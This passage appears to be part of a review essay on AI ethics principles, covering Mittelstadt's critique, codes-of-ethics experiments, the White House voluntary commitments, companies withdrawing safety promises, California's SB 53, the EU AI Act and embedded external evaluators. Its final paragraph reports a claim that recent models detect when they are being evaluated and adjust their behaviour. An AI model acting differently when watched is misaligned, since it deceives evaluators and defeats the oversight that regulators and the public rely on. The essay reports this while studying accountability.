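Both papers draw on *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), by the American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert. They objected that no moral theory connects medicine's four principles, so they give no unified guidance when they conflict. Clouser and Gert called the principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters", a remark quoted in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*. A doctor can learn from the principle of justice, for example, that she should be concerned with justice, but not what is just. Beauchamp and Childress generally tried to incorporate criticism into their method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Gert held to a rival approach.

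Clouser and Gert raised this objection about medicine before Mittelstadt wrote about AI. Since medicine also has contested concepts and conflicting principles, the difference he draws between the two fields has to lie in the committees, boards and precedents that allow doctors to reach decisions anyway.

The two papers also agree that lists of principles postpone the real debate. Whittlestone and colleagues write that principles can look like the result of a meaningful debate when "they are simply postponing it", and Mittelstadt writes that the hard part of ethics "is kicked down the road like the proverbial can". He does not cite their conference paper, but for the comparison with medical ethics he cites a longer research roadmap that the same four researchers wrote with Kanta Dihal for the Nuffield Foundation. According to the Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*,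 the roadmap sets three tasks: clearing up ambiguous terms, resolving the four tensions, and gathering better evidence about how AI affects different groups.

They differ mainly over what should happen next. Whittlestone and colleagues want researchers and the public to identify tensions and work out how to resolve them, and they expect the results to inform standards and regulation. Mittelstadt puts more weight on institutions that can hold companies accountable. He is also more relaxed about disagreement, which he thinks people should expect and even welcome. Their views partly overlap, since Cave warned when the roadmap came out that principles could distract from "measures with real bite, like regulation".

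Each approach needs the other. A thorough public consultation about the risk score might conclude that false alarms matter most, but the company could ignore it. A licensing board with the power to stop the company would need something like the consultation to decide which measure to enforce.

### Whether guidelines are useless

Munn goes further than either paper and calls AI principles useless. He argues they are meaningless, isolated from an industry that ignores ethics, and toothless. To show that they are meaningless, he cites the Montreal principles, which promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures". AI may improve the lives of some people while its energy use harms other creatures, and the principle does not settle which matters more. A company can define such words to suit a product it has already designed. Munn thinks work on principles uses money and expertise that would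 do more good elsewhere. He recommends broader work on power and injustice, and narrower work such as auditing systems, documenting datasets and balancing them by gender and skin type.

Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, replies that Munn has picked weak examples and that better guidelines already contain his remedies. Transparency, which Munn recommends, is already the most common principle in the guidelines. Lundgren's main example is the guidelines he helped write for the SHERPA project, which develop seven principles into more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance explanation against performance according to the setting, and suggests that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing. He adds that a requirement only has to be clear enough for someone to judge whether a developer has met it, and does not have to specify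 a technical solution.

He also uses the same theorem about risk scores to defend vague principles. Because no system can satisfy every measure of fairness, he argues, a general principle can express the overall value while more detailed guidelines require developers to choose a measure and disclose their choice.

Lundgren shows that guidelines can be much more specific than Munn allows. But a written remedy is not evidence that anyone uses it, and some of Lundgren's examples remain open to dispute, such as the demand that developers balance two values "appropriately". His solution also leaves the choice with the developer, which is what worries Mittelstadt. Disclosure helps a customer who can go to a competitor, but it does little for a defendant, who cannot choose which score the court uses. Munn assumes that the effort spent on principles would otherwise go to better work. Yet one of the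 auditing schemes he praises relies on principles, since it checks a system against those of its own organisation.

Lundgren observes that many products would work well without tracking their users, and that the tracking serves the company's advertising business. This bears on the four tensions as well, because an apparent conflict between privacy and good service may be a conflict between privacy and a business model.

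### Norms from the field where AI is used

Some critics doubt that AI needs its own principles. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, remarks that there is no ethics of hammers or of differential equations. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that treating AI as new moral ground encourages developers to overlook norms that already apply to them. Therapists, for example, have strict duties of confidentiality, but companies have offered mental health chatbots as a substitute for therapy and then shared users' data for marketing. Economists who measure poverty have standards for validating their measures and explaining their limitations. Developers who estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data often skip these steps, so aid may go to the wrong places.

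Mussgnug proposes that AI should follow the established norms of the field in which people use it unless there is a good reason to depart from them. He accepts that some of those norms are unjust and that AI may be an opportunity to change them, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change. He thinks the proposal also applies to general-purpose models. Someone who works in a hospital, goes to church and takes part in politics has to respect the norms of each, so a model that works in many fields should too. Developers could adapt a model to each field or prohibit some uses.

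This partly answers Mittelstadt. AI development may lack a long professional history, but a diagnostic tool enters medicine, which has one, along with committees and precedents. The answer works best where a field's norms are detailed and someone enforces them on newcomers. Mussgnug reports, however, that regulators do not enforce American health privacy rules against mental health AI systems. Some questions are also new to the field. Courts have long experience of treating defendants fairly, but it is not obvious from that experience whether they should equalise false alarm rates or the reliability of flags across groups.

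### Case studies and ethics as a process

To turn principles into decisions, Mittelstadt proposes "bottom-up" ethics, in which researchers from several disciplines study AI systems that companies actually use, specify principles for those cases, and build up precedents for later ones. Companies would have to give these researchers access. He thought that most bottom-up work at the time took place in universities and favoured quantifiable concepts, such as fairness, and that the field relied too much on a few familiar cases.

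Case studies would help with specification because they would show which norms developers chose and what happened afterwards. A study of a risk score could record who chose the measure, what the alternatives were and how judges responded to the flags. But precedents guide doctors partly because hospitals and professional boards take notice of them. A published case study has no such authority at a software company, which could also refuse access to the cases that would embarrass it most.

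He also asks people to treat ethics as a process and to stop looking for technical fixes to old moral questions. A formula for fairness is easy to build into software, but it may leave out most of what people were arguing about. According to The Ethics Blog (2020), Michele Farisco, Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles similarly describe AI ethics as continual reflection more than a set of principles.

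An endless process can postpone decisions as much as a list of principles does. A court that uses a risk score has to set a threshold before the next hearing, whether or not anyone has settled what fairness means. Somebody needs the authority to set that threshold and a date for reviewing it.

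## Accountability, ethics washing and voluntary commitments

Mittelstadt's fourth claim is that little happens to companies that ignore ethical requirements, because developers rarely face anything like a doctor's risk of a malpractice claim or a lost licence. Even if a company agreed with a court on what a fair risk score requires, it could still ignore the agreement. Mittelstadt thought stronger accountability mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, partly because new rules would have to fit the laws of every sector that uses AI.

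*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions. Someone must be able to observe what a developer does, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost judges that American regulation of medical devices containing AI meets all three. The Food and Drug Administration reviews these devices before sale, collects reports of harm and can issue recalls. Rost rates COMPAS, a commercial risk score, lower because its maker can keep the method secret and no forum requires the maker to answer for errors. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest that a developer's accountability depends heavily on where people use the system.

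Medicine's legal accountability also relies on its professional norms. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) describe the test that British courts use in most negligence cases. A doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if most doctors would have done something else. A court that applied this test to an AI developer would struggle to identify an equivalent body of developers. A right to sue developers would therefore not by itself give people the legal protection that patients have. Mittelstadt's fourth claim, about accountability, partly depends on his second, about professional norms.

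### Whether codes of ethics change decisions

Mittelstadt's main evidence from computing is an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the other half only that it was built on strong ethical standards. All participants then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 scenarios involving issues such as user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers.

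The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In some scenarios it could not have helped much. For example, 32 of the 34 students who did not see the code chose to stay late at work rather than copy company data to a personal drive, as did 27 of the 29 who saw it.

Mittelstadt describes this as evidence that the code has little effect on developers' "day-to-day decision-making", a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The participants answered hypothetical questions, and the comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether the text of the code adds anything to a general reminder, and its samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) reports a similar result from a randomised trial, in which a multimedia version of the ACM code had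 no measurable effect on how 225 IT students and professionals answered a survey about ethical dilemmas.

One scenario in the 2018 experiment resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing to write such software, and the students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the students who knew about it may have differed in other ways. Still, an example of what happened to a company that cheated may influence developers more than a list of duties.

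None of this tests enforcement, which matters most for the fourth claim. On enforcement, Mittelstadt relies on *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis of over 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. He cites it for the finding that merely having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes work only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

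This supports his argument, but *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of the same question, notes that the finding about enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, which makes it less useful for restraining everyone else. Researchers also disagree about whether unenforced codes are useless. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

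### What a company's vocabulary can show

Critics of voluntary frameworks, the codes and safety policies that companies adopt without a legal obligation, often cite Mittelstadt to argue that principles need enforcement. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) cite him for this point in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a study of OpenAI's public language. They collected 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025 and counted words related to ethics, safety and similar concepts.

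Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used "ethics" most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title had included the word. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. "Ethics" was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Wilfley and colleagues argue that the language of safety favours technical experts over affected communities and social scientists. They conclude that the company engaged in significant ethics washing and that accountability has to come from outside.

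How often a company writes "ethics" does not show how thoroughly it tests its products. Word counts also depend on what a word means in context. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through rewards. A company that hardly uses ethical language is also an odd example of ethics washing. The charge would fit better if OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, but showing that would require comparing them with the company's actions. Wilfley and colleagues themselves call for research into how such statements correspond to technical practice.

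### The White House commitments

The largest attempt to check companies' promises covers eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, marking AI-generated images and audio, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording, then scored each of the 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

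The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the paper's individual scores are consistent with 17%.) No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

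These figures are not compliance rates. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Some scores are also generous. Companies that made no image or audio models received full credit for marking such content. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

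The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and may have been more cautious from the start. Estimating the effect would require comparing the companies' practices before and after they signed, preferably alongside those of companies that never signed.

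Mittelstadt's paper ends with eight questions for judging a statement of principles from the point of view of someone expected to follow it. The table applies them to the White House commitments, based mostly on Wang and colleagues' findings.

| Mittelstadt's question | The White House commitments |
|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and how? | The White House secured them from companies in three rounds, in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024 |
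| Who is it intended for, and what is its purpose? | Companies working on generative AI, to promote safety, security and trust until regulation covers the same issues |
| Why should I follow it? | The company gave its word in public, and its reputation may suffer |
| How do I follow or implement it? | Often unclear: "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, has no stated test |
| How should I resolve conflicting interpretations? | No procedure; even the two researchers who scored the companies disagreed at first on 117 of 480 judgements |
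| How will you know I am following it? | No monitoring, and only one commitment requires public reports |
| What happens if I fail to follow it? | No penalty |
| How can I raise disagreements or questions? | No formal channel |

The commitments do fairly well on the first two questions and badly on most of the others. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to each company's role, with a public report after six months on what the company did. This would help with the fourth and sixth questions. The seventh is harder to address, because a commitment with a penalty the company could not refuse would no longer be voluntary.

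### Promises that companies took back

A company can also change the promise itself. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Whittlestone and colleagues praised pledges of this kind for being specific. In February 2025 Google removed the list. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

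In its responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally. Its main reason was that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. In November 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers cited the dropped commitment.

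Both promises were far more specific than "AI should be fair", which made the reversals easy to see but did not prevent them. Making principles specific, the subject of Mittelstadt's third claim, is therefore no substitute for the accountability in his fourth. Neither reversal proves that the original promise was insincere. Anthropic's stated reason is that keeping a costly promise achieves little if its competitors do not do the same. Taken at face value, that supports a rule that binds them too. It is also a reason to discount promises that companies make before keeping them becomes expensive.

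Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from sensible revision, such as dropping a measure that a company has learned doesn't work. They scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall together. The scores describe what the policies commit companies to on paper, and a company may do more or less in practice.

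### Defences of ethics and of voluntary rules

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts much of this criticism, but in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) she warned against treating ethics itself as a public relations exercise. She argued that although companies misuse the word, moral philosophy is also a way of examining what companies and governments do, including whether a regulation is just. A critic who calls a company's ethics board a sham is making an ethical judgement and needs reasons for it. Her warning does not count against Mittelstadt, who wants ethics to continue as a process of argument. It applies better to critics who use his paper to dismiss ethical work in general.

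Delacroix and Wagner agree that many corporate ethics boards serve to prevent or weaken regulation, but they reject the idea that ethics and law compete for the same role. They call ethics the law's "critical best friend" and take British healthcare as their model. Until 1995 the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, mainly issued guidance on the misconduct for which they could lose their registration. It then began to set out what good practice involves. Mental health tribunals, which review whether a hospital may keep detaining a patient, must include lay members, so doctors do not decide this alone.

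According to Delacroix and Wagner, medicine's own professional bodies acquired real regulatory powers only relatively recently. This history makes medicine a more hopeful comparison than Mittelstadt's paper suggests, because AI's present weakness need not be permanent. But Delacroix and Wagner also say that the state must supply meaningful sanctions if technology's professional associations will not.

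The case for voluntary rules is mostly practical. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules let companies try different approaches, concentrate on goals other than avoiding legal risk, and follow one policy in countries with different laws. A voluntary policy can also show that a measure is feasible, and regulators can then ask other companies why they do less. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

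Voluntary rules can also become a basis for law. California and the European Union have built legal duties around the kind of safety policy that companies first wrote voluntarily. This is some evidence against Mittelstadt's claim that company declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate, although nobody knows whether stricter laws would have come sooner without the voluntary policies.

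### How far the law now enforces promises

Mittelstadt called for "binding and highly visible accountability structures", along with documentation of models and datasets and independent ethical audits. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, meets part of this call by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, a violation would be hard to prove. The fine is also small for large developers, which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

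SB 53 requires a company to follow its current published framework but allows the company to weaken it. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments.

The EU's AI Act goes further because the basic duties are in the law itself. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Developers that don't sign still have the same legal duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies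 still choose much of the detail in their frameworks, so enforcement will depend on how closely the AI Office examines them.

Regulators and the public also need to know what happens inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

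This answers Mittelstadt's sixth question, about how anyone would know that a company is following its principles, better than the White House commitments did. A report by outsiders who have seen internal evidence is harder to dismiss than a company's own blog post. But access to a company may not be enough to assess its models. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Assessors who find a broken promise can publish it, subject to the redactions, but only a regulator or a court can impose a fine.
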